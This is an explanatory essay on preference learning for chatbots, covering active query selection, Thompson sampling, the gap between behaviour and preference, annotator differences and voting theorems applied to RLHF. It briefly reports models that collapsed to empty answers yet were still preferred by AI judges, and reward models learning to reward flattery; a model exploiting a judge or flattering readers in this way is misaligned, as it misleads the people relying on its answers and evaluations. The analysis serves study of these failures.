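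Most of those 110 answers go to a pair on which people prefer the better answer only 52.5% of the time, so a chatbot that got this pair wrong would hardly disappoint anyone. The example is good evidence that D-optimal design can waste questions when the goal is to order every pair correctly, but weaker evidence that a developer would get a better chatbot for the money. Zhao and Jun also report needing fewer labels than existing methods on real preference datasets. However, their other algorithm, which has the stronger guarantee, must repeat all its chosen questions at the end, because the standard confidence intervals don't hold when earlier answers influence the choice of later questions.

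The strongest evidence against a large saving for language models comes from *Random Is Hard to Beat* by Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026). They trained small models with online DPO, in which the model being trained writes the responses for each new round of comparisons. They used 10,000 examples each for harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, and AI judges supplied the labels. One group of runs used random pairs, and the other used an active method to choose pairs, with the same number of labels. For the harmlessness runs, the table shows how often each judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's, averaged over three runs.

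| Judge | Llama-3.2-3B, random / active | Qwen3-1.7B, random / active | Gemma-2B, random / active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 85.5% / 78.5% | 85.1% / 66.4% | 68.5% / 65.1% |
| Skywork | 77.1% / 72.7% | 60.9% / 61.5% | 73.6% / 72.7% |
| Beaver | 86.3% / 87.5% | 60.2% / 60.5% | 54.9% / 75.9% |
| DeBERTa | 73.7% / 96.5% | 97.9% / 96.7% | 78.9% / 97.4% |

With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection did better than active selection for all three models. Active selection was ahead by 18 to 23 percentage points in three cases with the Beaver and DeBERTa judges, but the random runs in those cases varied enormously because some collapsed. In one example, Gemma-2B learned to give only empty answers, yet the Beaver judge still preferred it more than 70% of the time. Active selection seems to have prevented some of these collapses. With Beaver as the judge, Gemma-2B's average score on seven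 standard tests fell by 9.6 points with random selection but did not fall with active selection.

This study's active method picks the prompts on which the model's responses vary most, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap in reward. Those pairs have the smallest p(1 − p), so the method does almost the opposite of selecting for high Fisher information, and the study doesn't test the D-optimal rule that Stanford teaches. The models had at most seven billion parameters, and both methods received the full set of labels, so the results don't show how either would do with a fifth as many. Still, a method that made each label five times as useful would normally produce a visibly better model from the same number of labels, unless the models trained with random selection had already learned nearly all they could.

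Oh and colleagues also found that active selection took 181 seconds per round instead of nine. That is a serious drawback when an AI judge supplies labels almost for free. With human labelers, three more minutes on one graphics chip would probably cost much less than the labels.

Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs work well because modern models learn so much in their initial training that they need little steering. Stanford's slides, however, list larger models among the cases where active learning helps. The models Oh and colleagues tested were too small to settle this.

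An 80% saving is believable for a problem with a few well-defined unknowns, such as the doctor's threshold. The slides include no experiment showing a saving that large for language models. Their only similar figure is five to ten times fewer demonstrations for robots, which came from better pretrained features rather than better questions. A team with a limited budget should therefore compare a small batch of chosen pairs with an equal batch of random ones before paying for anything more elaborate.

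Choosing whom to ask gets much less attention, although it also affects which groups the data represent. Zhao and Jun mention a 2024 method by Pangpang Liu and others that selects questions and also selects annotators by expertise. Stanford's slides on elicitation cover only the choice of questions.

### Acting while preferences are uncertain

An annotator's answers are used only to measure preferences, but a chatbot's users also have to rely on the answers it shows them. A pair of bad answers might reveal a lot about a user's preferences and still be the wrong thing to show. Stanford's *Action* chapter describes the goal as changing from reducing uncertainty to managing it. The system has to balance showing what it expects the user to like against trying something else that might be better.

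Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed for clinical trials in 1933, does this in four steps:

1. Find the weights that best fit the user's choices so far.
2. Approximate the remaining uncertainty with a bell curve around those weights.
3. Draw one set of weights at random from the curve.
4. Show the item with the highest utility under those weights, then add the user's response to the data and start again.

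In Stanford's example, a user has one weight, estimated at 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and three items have feature values of 0.5, 1.0 and −0.3. Each round, the system draws a weight from this distribution and selects the item at 1.0 if the draw is positive or the one at −0.3 if it is negative. Negative draws happen 0.8% of the time, or about once in 120 rounds. If the system were overconfident and used half the standard deviation, they would happen about once in a million rounds. Stanford warns that the method depends on an accurate estimate of the uncertainty, and that the standard guarantees assume tastes don't change.

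The chapter also calls online DPO "essentially Thompson Sampling", which is misleading. Online DPO's varied responses all come from one fitted policy. Their variety depends on β and the reference policy, and doesn't reflect how much the developer still has to learn about the user.

A dueling bandit shows pairs of options and learns only which one wins. Researchers judge it by its regret, the total shortfall compared with always showing the best option. Suppose the best option would beat the two options shown 60% and 70% of the time. Weak regret counts the better of the two, adding 0.1 for that round (0.6 minus 0.5), while strong regret counts the worse and adds 0.2. The Interleaved Filter algorithm keeps a champion and compares it with every remaining rival, dropping rivals that are clearly worse and replacing the champion when a rival is clearly better. The algorithm requires the options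 to have a consistent order from best to worst, so it can fail for a group whose majority preferences form a cycle.

Both methods assume that the person answers without planning for how the system will use the answers. An assistance game, which Stanford teaches under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, makes the person a player. Only the person knows the goal, but the person and the machine receive the same reward, so the person may do best by teaching the machine. A user who would enjoy a long answer today but usually wants short ones might pick the short one so that the system learns the habit. A Bradley–Terry model would record that choice as a preference for today's short answer, whereas a machine in an assistance game can interpret it as a lesson. That interpretation is only right if the user is fairly rational and is trying to teach. Stanford points out that real users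 may be inattentive, or may not know that their behaviour is being treated as preference data.

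## When behaviour is not preference, and whose behaviour is recorded

Inattentive users are one example of what CS329H calls the inversion problem. The same preference can produce different behaviour when a person is tired, hurried or tempted, so behaviour alone doesn't reveal the preference.

### Snacks and tired doctors

Stanford uses two examples to teach that behaviour does not always reveal preference. In the first, a smart pantry records what its owner eats and restocks to match. The owner eats Doritos whenever they are within reach, so the pantry orders more, although the owner might rather eat something healthier. In the second, a doctor's prescribing changes over the day as fatigue builds up. A system that learns equally from every decision will mistake the effects of fatigue in the late-afternoon decisions for medical judgment.

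The idea comes from *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023), which Jens Ludwig and Manish Raghavan co-wrote. In their version, the owner already had a compromise that worked, which was to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry ruined it by predicting the owner's eating correctly. Their doctor is a radiologist, and they cite research suggesting that errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift. As far as they know, no program that automates medical judgments allows for fatigue, and developers typically don't record how long the doctor had been working. (Stanford's *Inversion* chapter credits the idea to a 2018 paper on judges' bail decisions by some of the same people, but the 2023 article presents the inversion framing as new.)

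Their best evidence comes from a 2022 audit of Facebook. The news feed algorithm ranked posts by Black friends lower for white American users, and posts by white friends lower for Black users. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. Yet when asked which posts they wanted to see, users valued both groups' posts about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully, showed no such pattern. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Users' quick clicks were apparently more biased than their considered answers.

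An exercise in Stanford's text gives a numerical example of the problem. Suppose 60% of both junior and senior reviewers at a conference are experts. Experts write a long review in 90% of cases when they have plenty of time and in 30% when they are short of time. For non-experts, the figures are 20% and 10%. Juniors are short of time in 70% of cases and seniors in 10%. If time affects both groups alike, seniors write long reviews in 58% of cases and juniors in 34%, although they are equally expert.

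A long review is about equally good evidence of expertise from either group, since 87% of the seniors and 85% of the juniors who write one are experts. Short reviews are misleading because 47% of the juniors who write them are experts, compared with 23% of the seniors. If a developer treats length as a sign of expertise, the experts they overlook will mostly be juniors.

Annotators of chatbot answers also get tired and rushed. If a flattering answer appeals to people reading quickly, a reward model trained on their choices will reward flattery.

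### Why any behaviour fits any goal

More data can't solve the inversion problem without further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. The argument has four steps:

1. What a person does depends on a goal and on a decision rule that turns the goal into actions. The rule includes all the person's biases and limitations.
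2. An observer sees only the actions. Suppose the observer even knows what the person would do in every possible situation.
3. For any goal at all, some decision rule turns it into exactly those actions. One such rule ignores the goal and simply produces them.
4. The actions therefore rule out no goal.

The Bradley–Terry formula gives a simple example of this. If a reader picks the goldfish couplets over another poem 73% of the time, the couplets' utility could be 1 higher than the other poem's, assuming the reader tends to pick the better poem, or 1 lower, assuming the reader tends to pick the worse one. Both explanations fit any number of comparisons equally well.

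The obvious reply is that the second explanation is silly and that an observer should choose the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the rule together. Since the two together must reproduce the behaviour, the program can't be much shorter than one that describes the behaviour directly. Several absurd explanations come close to that minimum:

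- The person has no goal, and the rule just produces the actions.
- The person's goal is to do exactly what they do at each moment, and the rule takes the best immediate action.
- The person's goal is to avoid doing exactly that, and the rule takes the worst immediate action.

A sensible explanation, such as that the pantry's owner wants to eat less but has weak self-control, is probably longer because it has to describe a goal and a bias separately. Reversing both the goal and the rule adds almost nothing to the program, so the theory that the owner wants to eat as much as possible and is bad at it is about as simple as the sensible one.

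The four-step argument is secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann call its proof trivial. The result about simplicity is less firm. It depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, a term with no agreed definition, and they describe parts of the result as semi-formal.

Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because answering a survey is also behaviour. An observer who trusts the survey more than the snacking is assuming something about when people's actions reflect their goals, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people share many such assumptions.

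### Supplying the missing assumption

One way to handle the gap between behaviour and preference is to assume a specific model of error. Bradley–Terry already does this by treating mistakes as random, but it infers the wrong preferences when mistakes are systematic. If someone mistakenly reaches for Doritos every evening, the model will infer that this person strongly likes Doritos.

A model of the particular bias can do better. Kleinberg and Mullainathan mention a person who would take $5 today over $10 tomorrow, but $10 next Sunday over $5 the day before. Economists explain both choices with one rule, which multiplies the value of anything that isn't immediate by a constant. If the constant is 0.4, tomorrow's $10 feels like $4, so the person takes $5 today. Next weekend's $10 and $5 feel like $4 and $2, so the person chooses the $10. An economist still has to decide that the patient choice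 shows what the person really wants, because that can't be determined from the choices alone.

Even the correct model of error may leave the goal uncertain. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves this for the model CS224R uses, in which choices between trajectories depend on total reward. Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a door. Adding two points to every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the model still predicts the same choices between them. But the robot now gains a point per step, so it does best by never reaching the door.

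*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how much ambiguity remains under each of the field's most common behavioural models, and what happens when the model is wrong. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies the ambiguity for people whose impatience varies with the delay, as in the $5 example.

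Another approach is to use several kinds of feedback. Clicking on an article is more automatic than reading it to the end or commenting on it, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest looking for content where these measures disagree. Surveying people about every item would cost too much, but a small survey can show how to interpret a much larger set of behavioural data. For example, it might show that 50-year-old pantry owners deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes mind much less.

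People click on the top search engine results partly because of their position. Researchers measured this effect with eye-tracking, and developers successfully corrected their rankings for it without a full theory of what searchers want.

This is the most practical of the replies, and parts of it are easy to apply to preference data. Stanford suggests asking annotators how confident they are, having them discuss answers before choosing, and modelling their fatigue. Giving more weight to careful judgments reduces a bias but may not remove it. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more active approach, in which AI acts as a thought partner to help people work out their considered preferences.

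Another reply is to study which decision rules a human brain could carry out. Some apparent biases may be sensible ways to save effort, and knowing the limits on human thinking would make some rules more plausible than others. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this approach extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution. Feasibility alone wouldn't exclude the absurd explanations either, because choosing the worst option takes no more computation than choosing the best.

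Preference learning can still work despite the theorem, because learning from behaviour always involves assumptions. But a developer can't test the crucial assumption by checking how well a model predicts choices, because the rival explanations predict exactly the same choices.

### Style control: a bias or a taste?

Style control is a practical case of the same problem. On a leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena, some models may do well partly because they write long answers with many headings and lists. The correction adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

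P(A preferred to B) = σ(u(A) − u(B) + γs).

Here s measures the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the weight people seem to give it. The analyst estimates γ along with the utilities. For length, s could be the difference in word count divided by the total. Headings, lists and bold text can each have their own term. The analyst then ranks the models by u alone.

Suppose a wordy chatbot beats a terse one 60% of the time, and its answers are typically 600 words long while the terse one's are 300. The ordinary model gives the wordy chatbot a lead of 0.41. The style difference s is 300/900, or a third. If γ is 1.5, length accounts for 0.5 of the gap, which leaves the wordy chatbot 0.09 behind. On the scale used for chess ratings, its lead of 70 points becomes a deficit of 16. The adjusted model predicts that the terse chatbot would win 52% of the time if both wrote answers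 of the same length.

To estimate γ, the analyst needs answers of varying length from the same chatbots. If the wordier chatbot always wrote exactly twice as much as the other, the analyst couldn't use comparisons between the two to separate the effect of length from that of quality.

Variation in length doesn't fully solve the problem, because longer answers often contain more content. If the extra 300 words include a worked example that readers found useful, γ will absorb some of the example's value, and the correction will penalise the chatbot for being helpful. The analyst could reduce this error by having people compare two versions of the same answer that differ only in formatting.

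Even a perfect estimate of γ wouldn't show whether style is a bias. A reader may want headings because they make an answer easier to use, or may mistake a neat answer for a correct one. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, the formula is the same in both cases, so the analyst has to decide whether γs belongs to the reader's goal or to the reader's errors.

Other kinds of feedback can help show why people prefer longer answers. If they stop preferring the longer answer once they have checked the facts, its length was probably misleading them. If they still prefer it after using both answers, they probably like longer answers. The result may well differ between a student who wants an explanation and a programmer who wants one line of code. A leaderboard should therefore publish both rankings, the length-corrected one for readers who care mainly about content and the ordinary one for those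 who want to know what people choose. Developers who train on the choices have a harder decision, because they have to pick one way for the reward model to treat length.

### Whose preferences each stage counts

Stanford's *Inversion* chapter argues that developers decide whose behaviour gets recorded, and how much it counts, at every stage, whether or not they notice. Its peer-review assistant serves a conference with 10,000 papers and 5,000 reviewers, and learns from the reviewers' past reviews.

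When eliciting preferences, developers might collect more data from reviewers who write long reviews on time. With the figures from the exercise, a senior would get 1.7 times as many queries as an equally expert junior. Stanford's remedy is stratified sampling, in which developers divide reviewers into groups, for example by seniority or first language, and set a minimum amount of data for each. They can still choose the most informative questions within a group.

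Stanford also warns that choosing questions by Fisher information may leave minorities out. The risk is greatest when the model has no way to represent how a small group differs. If the model has separate weights for the group, those weights will be uncertain, so the method will tend to choose questions about them, just as it chose a question on warmth after one on detail.

Luce's independence condition fits some reviewers worse than others. Someone who has already reviewed two similar papers may not want a third. According to the Stanford course, overworked juniors are likely to be in this position more often. The course proposes subtracting a penalty from a paper's utility for each review the person has already done. As written, the penalty is the same for every paper, so it cancels when two papers are compared. It can predict that a busy reviewer will turn papers down, but not which of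 two papers the reviewer will prefer. For that, the penalty would have to depend on the paper, for example on its length or its similarity to earlier ones.

If every review counts equally, people who write more reviews have more influence. For example, if 30% of reviewers are senior and each writes three times as many reviews as a junior, seniors supply 56% of the data. Developers could instead give each person equal weight, but the model's estimates would then be noisier because they would depend more on people who wrote few reviews.

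The assistant could help a harsh reviewer write harsh reviews, or push everyone towards a community standard. In another of Stanford's exercises, 30% of reviewers prefer a tone of −0.8, where negative means harsh, and the rest prefer 0.6. Moving everyone halfway to a standard of 0.3 cuts the total harshness that authors experience by 69%, but also makes the constructive reviewers less constructive, from 0.6 to 0.45. Stanford's default is to follow the reviewer's preference, with exceptions when it hurts other people or when the reviewer formed it while exhausted.

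The stages can reinforce one another. If the assistant works badly for juniors, they may use it less and supply less data, which makes it work even worse for them. Stanford's chapter gives an example in which a 10% sampling bias can become a 40% performance gap after one such cycle, but elsewhere in the chapter, and in the slides for Stanford's *Whose Preferences?*, a 10% advantage takes 15 rounds to reach 40%. Neither version cites measurements, so the figure is best treated as an illustration.

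The chapter's own mathematics doesn't give a single number for the gap between seniors and juniors either. In its formula, each round raises the ratio of senior to junior quality to the power of 1.2. An initial ratio of 1.1 becomes 1.12 after one round, 1.4 after seven and more than 4 after 15. If extra data brings diminishing returns, the power could be below 1 and the gap would shrink. In one exercise, students simulate a slightly different loop that starts with quality at 1.0 for seniors and 0.9 for juniors. With the supplied numbers, the groups are level after one round, and juniors lead 0.48 to 0.44 after two.

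### How much do groups of annotators differ?

Measured differences between groups are real but mostly smaller than Stanford's illustration might suggest. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 online workers pairs of comments, many of them toxic, that differed only in the group they mentioned. The researchers chose these 1,500 pairs because earlier annotators had disagreed on them. They asked each worker to judge, for 20 pairs, whether it would be unfair to delete one comment but not the other, and how the average American would answer.

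The table gives the odds that members of a group accepted unequal treatment, relative to a comparison group. A figure below 1 means the group's members were more likely than the comparison group to want both comments treated alike.

| Group | Compared with | Own opinion | Guess about the average American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 38 or over | Under 38 | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| Independent | Democrat | 0.81 | 0.68 |
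| Republican | Democrat | 1.10 (not significant) | 1.13 |
| High school | Bachelor's degree | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| White | Non-white | 0.94 (not significant) | 0.91 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 0.94 (not significant) | 1.25 |

(Lerner and colleagues' discussion reverses the direction of the age effect.) The gaps are modest. If 30% of graduates accepted unequal treatment, an odds ratio of 0.79 would mean that about 25% of people with only a high-school education did. Several groups differed more in what they thought other people believed than in what they believed themselves. This matters for preference data because annotators who are asked to judge on behalf of a typical user are making the same kind of guess about other people.

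Lerner and colleagues then trained models to predict the guesses about the average American. Models trained on one group's answers didn't usually predict that group best. But the models were more accurate for better-represented combinations of race, age, gender and politics, which supports Stanford's concern about sampling.

A majority vote of models trained on separate groups, which gives each group's model equal weight, did significantly better than a single model for nine of the 24 combinations and significantly worse for none. This is the closest test here of Stanford's equal weighting, but the improvement may not come from equal weighting, because combining several models often improves predictions anyway, and the vote also helped the largest combination. It would be fairer to compare this vote with a vote of several models each trained on everyone's answers.

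Differences between individuals can be much larger. In *From Efficiency to Equity*, Gowaikar, Mushkani and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict how 1,000 people, chosen for their varied tastes, rated jokes. With ordinary scaling of the ratings, the model's error for the worst-served fifth of people was nearly five times its error for the best-served fifth. A different scaling method reduced the ratio to 2.8 but more than tripled the average error, perhaps partly because it changes the ratings' scale.

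Every person in that experiment had rated all 100 jokes, so unequal sampling can't explain the gap. The model predicted a single score for each joke, which was bound to be wrong for people with unusual tastes. Stratified sampling ensures that such people are in the data, but a single score still won't fit everyone.

Developers often can't measure these gaps in their own data. Gowaikar and colleagues point out that several widely used preference datasets, including WebGPT and Helpful and Harmless, don't record which annotator made each choice. Adding an anonymous identifier would take very little effort. Without one, nobody can correct for a heavy contributor, a tired annotator or a group whose answers the model predicts badly.

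## Voting theorems and what they do and do not show about preference training

If preference datasets recorded who made each choice, developers could see how much annotators disagree, but they would still have to decide what a single model should do for all of them. Engineers usually treat conflicting choices as noise around a shared opinion. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that when annotators want different things, fitting a reward model combines their preferences even if no one has chosen how to combine them. This is why a machine learning course such as CS329H teaches social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions.

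### A majority that contradicts itself

Suppose three annotators rank three answers to a question about headaches: a brief one, a detailed one, and a cautious one that mostly recommends seeing a doctor.

| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Brief | Detailed | Cautious |
| Ben | Detailed | Cautious | Brief |
| Cleo | Cautious | Brief | Detailed |

Ana and Cleo prefer the brief answer to the detailed one, Ana and Ben prefer the detailed answer to the cautious one, and Ben and Cleo prefer the cautious answer to the brief one. The majority preferences form a cycle, although each annotator's own preferences are consistent. Whichever answer the developer picks, there is another that two of the three annotators prefer.

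Voting rules break such cycles in different ways. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8), and three voting rules each pick a different winner. Instant-runoff voting drops the alternative with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B. The ranked pairs method ignores the narrowest majority, A over B, which puts B first. Borda's rule picks C, with a Borda score of 54%, against 52% for B and 43% for A.

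### Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Arrow studied rules that take a ranking from each person and return a ranking for the group. The group's ranking must cover every pair of alternatives and contain no cycles. For a finite group of two or more people and at least three alternatives, Arrow proved that no rule meets all four of the following conditions, which Maskin (2024), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, explains in plain terms:

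- Unrestricted preferences: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- Arrow's independence condition: the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how its members rank those two.
- No dictator: there is no one person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.

Majority voting on each pair fails the first condition because it produces a cycle instead of a ranking for Ana, Ben and Cleo. Stanford's chapter summary mentions only the other three conditions, which makes the theorem look stronger than it is. The first workaround the chapter teaches is to restrict people's preferences.

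The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about rules that pick a single winner. Suppose there are at least three alternatives and people may rank them in any strict order. Stanford University's glossary lists three further conditions:

- The rule is deterministic, so the same rankings always produce the same winner.
- Every alternative wins for some combination of rankings.
- The rule is strategy-proof, which means that nobody can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

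Any rule that meets all of these is a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite always wins.

Borda's rule is not a dictatorship, so it must sometimes reward misreporting. In the 23-voter example, one of the nine people who rank B first and C second could report B, A, C instead. C then ties with B, and B wins if ties go to the alphabetically earlier answer. The theorem guarantees such an opportunity for at least one combination of rankings, but Stanford's statement that non-dictatorial rules are "always manipulable" could wrongly suggest that every vote has one.

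### Two different conditions called IIA

Arrow's independence condition and Luce's are both abbreviated IIA, but they apply to different changes. Luce's condition requires the odds of choosing one alternative over another to stay the same when other alternatives are added or removed and preferences are fixed. Arrow's requires the group's ranking of two alternatives to stay the same when the set of alternatives is fixed and people change their minds only about a third.

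An example adapted from Maskin meets Luce's condition but not Arrow's. Suppose 45% of users rank three answers A, C, B, and 55% rank them B, A, C. The Borda scores are 72.5% for A, 55% for B and 22.5% for C. A chatbot picks from whichever answers are available, with probabilities proportional to these fixed scores. The odds of A over B are 1.32 whether or not C is available, so Luce's condition holds. If the 45% now change their ranking to A, B, C, B's score rises to 77.5% and overtakes A's. This violates Arrow's condition because no user has changed their ranking of A relative to B.

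Choices can also violate Luce's condition when the voting rule meets Arrow's. In the earlier example of a concise answer, A, and a detailed one, B, adding a near-copy of B doubled the odds of choosing A over B, which violates Luce's condition. But the result of a majority vote between A and B does not depend on anyone's opinion of the near-copy, so pairwise majority voting meets Arrow's condition. Evidence that near-copies make the Bradley–Terry formula fail is therefore not evidence for Arrow's theorem.

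### Does Arrow's theorem show that RLHF is unfair?

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) argues from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model with RLHF while treating every annotator equally. This doesn't follow, because Borda's rule, instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs all treat voters equally. They fail Arrow's independence condition, but whether that makes them unfair is a separate question. (The paper's example of two rules that disagree also swaps their winners. In fact, plurality voting picks the option with 45% of first places, while a ranked-choice runoff picks the one with 30%.) Stanford University's chapter on whose preferences count is similarly loose in concluding from these theorems that "no mechanism satisfies all properties".

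The theorem's first premise is that everyone ranks every alternative, which *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) describes as the standard setting for voting theory. In RLHF, annotators compare only a few answers, but this does not let developers avoid the theorem's limits. Given complete rankings, they could still use any rule that needs only a few comparisons and ignore the rest, so such a rule faces the same limits with less information. Halpern and colleagues add that developers have to extend the results to new answers, new prompts and people they never asked.

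The premise of unrestricted preferences holds in principle, since developers can't exclude any ranking in advance, but it matters less for some prompts than others. Arrow's theorem guarantees only that a rule fails for some combination of rankings. If nearly everyone prefers correct to incorrect arithmetic, majority voting works well on arithmetic. Cycles are more likely when people weigh several qualities differently, as Ana, Ben and Cleo do.

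The third premise is that the output is a deterministic ranking. A reward model produces one because it gives each answer a fixed score. It is consistent with the theorem because it violates Arrow's independence condition, since under ideal conditions it ranks answers as Borda's rule does. A policy produces probabilities instead, so a method that trains the policy without scoring each answer can avoid the premise. Halpern and colleagues describe one target for such a method, the maximal lottery. On average, people prefer its answers at least half the time to those from any other set of probabilities. In the example of Ana, Ben and Cleo, it gives each answer a probability of one third. In the 23-voter example, it gives B 64%, A 27% and C, the winner under Borda's rule, 9%.

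Finally, the voting rules covered by Arrow's theorem receive no information about how strongly people feel. A single comparison doesn't record this either, so the same is mostly true of preference data. Ratings record some of it, and the time an annotator takes to decide may too. But to compare ratings across people, developers have to assume that one person's 8 out of 10 means the same as another's, and people can exaggerate.

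The theorem applies to the reward model, but it shows only that the developer must give up one of Arrow's conditions. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, by aashishreddy, quotes Korinek and Balwit, who likewise see no reason to abandon alignment with society as a whole. Mishra's practical advice that developers publish their voting rule along with the model is still sound, because different rules can produce different models from the same annotators.

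### When chance decides

Gibbard extended the manipulation result to random rules in 1977. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) explains that, with at least three alternatives and strict rankings, every strategy-proof random rule is a lottery over unilateral rules, where the outcome depends on only one person's ranking, and duple rules, where only two alternatives can ever win. If the rule must also never pick an alternative that everyone likes less than some other one, only random dictatorships remain, according to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015). A random dictatorship picks a person at random and uses their favourite, and the only one that treats everyone equally gives each person the same chance of being picked.

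Choosing a dictator at random is much fairer than having a permanent one. If 60% of users want concise answers, the chatbot gives a concise answer 60% of the time. But the rule ignores everything below each person's first choice. Suppose half the users rank three answers A, C, B and the other half B, C, A, and everyone likes C almost as much as their favourite. The chatbot will never give C. And if 1% of annotators' first choice is an explanation of how to build a bomb, the chatbot will give one 1% of the time.

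Strategy-proofness requires that voters never gain by lying, even if they know everyone else's ranking. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) instead assumes that voters have only rough beliefs about one another, and constructs variants of plurality and instant-runoff voting under which, with enough voters, a voter can gain almost nothing by lying. Contractors paid to judge answers know little about each other's choices and probably care little about the result, so manipulation is likely to be a bigger problem with ratings from the public.

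### Three ways round the theorems

Stanford's textbook teaches several ways to avoid the two main theorems.

One way around these theorems is to restrict the question to a matter on which preferences are single-peaked. The alternatives then lie on a line, and each person has an ideal point and likes alternatives less the further they are from it in either direction. Answer length is a plausible example. Suppose five users' ideal lengths are 100, 300, 500, 700 and 900 words. The median, 500, beats any other length in a majority vote. If the median sets the length, the user who wants 100 words can't shorten the answer by asking for none, because the median is still 500. Asking for more than 500 would only make the answer longer.

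An average doesn't have this protection. Conitzer and colleagues describe an evaluator who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 when two others give it a 6. Reporting 0 instead lowers the average from 5 to 4 but leaves the median at 6. Developers can also add fixed "phantom" votes without giving anyone a reason to lie. Two phantom votes for 100 words would lower the median length from 500 to 300. More generally, *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt, 2023) studies preferences for which some alternative always beats every other by majority. With an odd number of voters, picking that alternative is strategy-proof.

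Single-peakedness is easy to test with three alternatives, because nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last. Ana, Ben and Cleo each rank a different answer last, so no order of the answers makes their preferences single-peaked. Real answers differ in length, caution and tone, so the median rule is better suited to choosing a single setting, such as length, than to choosing whole answers.

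Another approach is to weaken Arrow's independence condition. Maskin argues that the condition is too strict because it excludes evidence about strength of preference. When 45% of users ranked C between A and B, their ranking suggested that they liked A much more than B. Once they moved C to the bottom, the gap was probably smaller. Maskin's weaker condition fixes the group's ranking of A and B only if everyone keeps them in the same order with the same number of alternatives between them. Only Borda's rule satisfies this condition together with several others that nearly all common voting rules meet. Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters, but *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite groups by adding a new axiom.

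Maskin's argument about strength of preference works less well for chatbots. It assumes that an observer has no reason in advance to treat any alternative differently from the others, but language models often write near-copies. Suppose 60% of users prefer A to B. The developer adds B′, which is B with a typing error, and everyone ranks it just below B. A's Borda score is still 60%, but B's rises from 40% to 70%, so B wins. Users who prefer B now rank B′ between B and A, but that doesn't indicate how strongly they prefer B to A.

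Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. Users rate notes that other users have attached to posts, and the system predicts user u's rating of note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

Here μ is a baseline, i_u is how generous the user is, and i_n is how helpful the note is. The last term is high when the user's position, f_u, is on the same side as the note's, f_n. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, the system learns these positions from the ratings and doesn't use labels such as "liberal" or "conservative". Under X's original thresholds, from *Birdwatch* (2022) and also given in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as helpful if i_n is at least 0.40 and as unhelpful if it is −0.08 or lower. Otherwise it needs more ratings.

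Suppose 90% of users are in one camp, at position 1, and the other 10% are in a second camp, at position −1. Let μ + i_u be 0.2 for every user, and count a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The two notes below have these values if we ignore the penalties used in fitting.

| Note | Larger camp | Smaller camp | Average | i_n | f_n | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% helpful | 0% helpful | 90% | 0.3 | 0.5 | No |
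| Second | 80% helpful | 80% helpful | 80% | 0.6 | 0 | Yes |

Stanford compares this with finding a Condorcet winner, but the comparison is loose. More users rate the first note above the second (18% of all users) than the reverse (8%).

The system violates Arrow's independence condition because it uses a user's ratings of other notes to determine their position, which affects how it interprets their rating of a given note. It also protects minorities only along the line of disagreement it has learned. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses a single dimension to avoid overfitting, so a note that divides people over something else could still pass. An accurate note that one camp dislikes may never appear. To use this method for chatbots, a developer would need several ratings of each answer and a record of who gave them.

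### The liberal paradox and content rules

In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that even a small amount of individual freedom can conflict with unanimity. Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one controversial book. Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

- Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd do so.
- Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it than have nobody do so.

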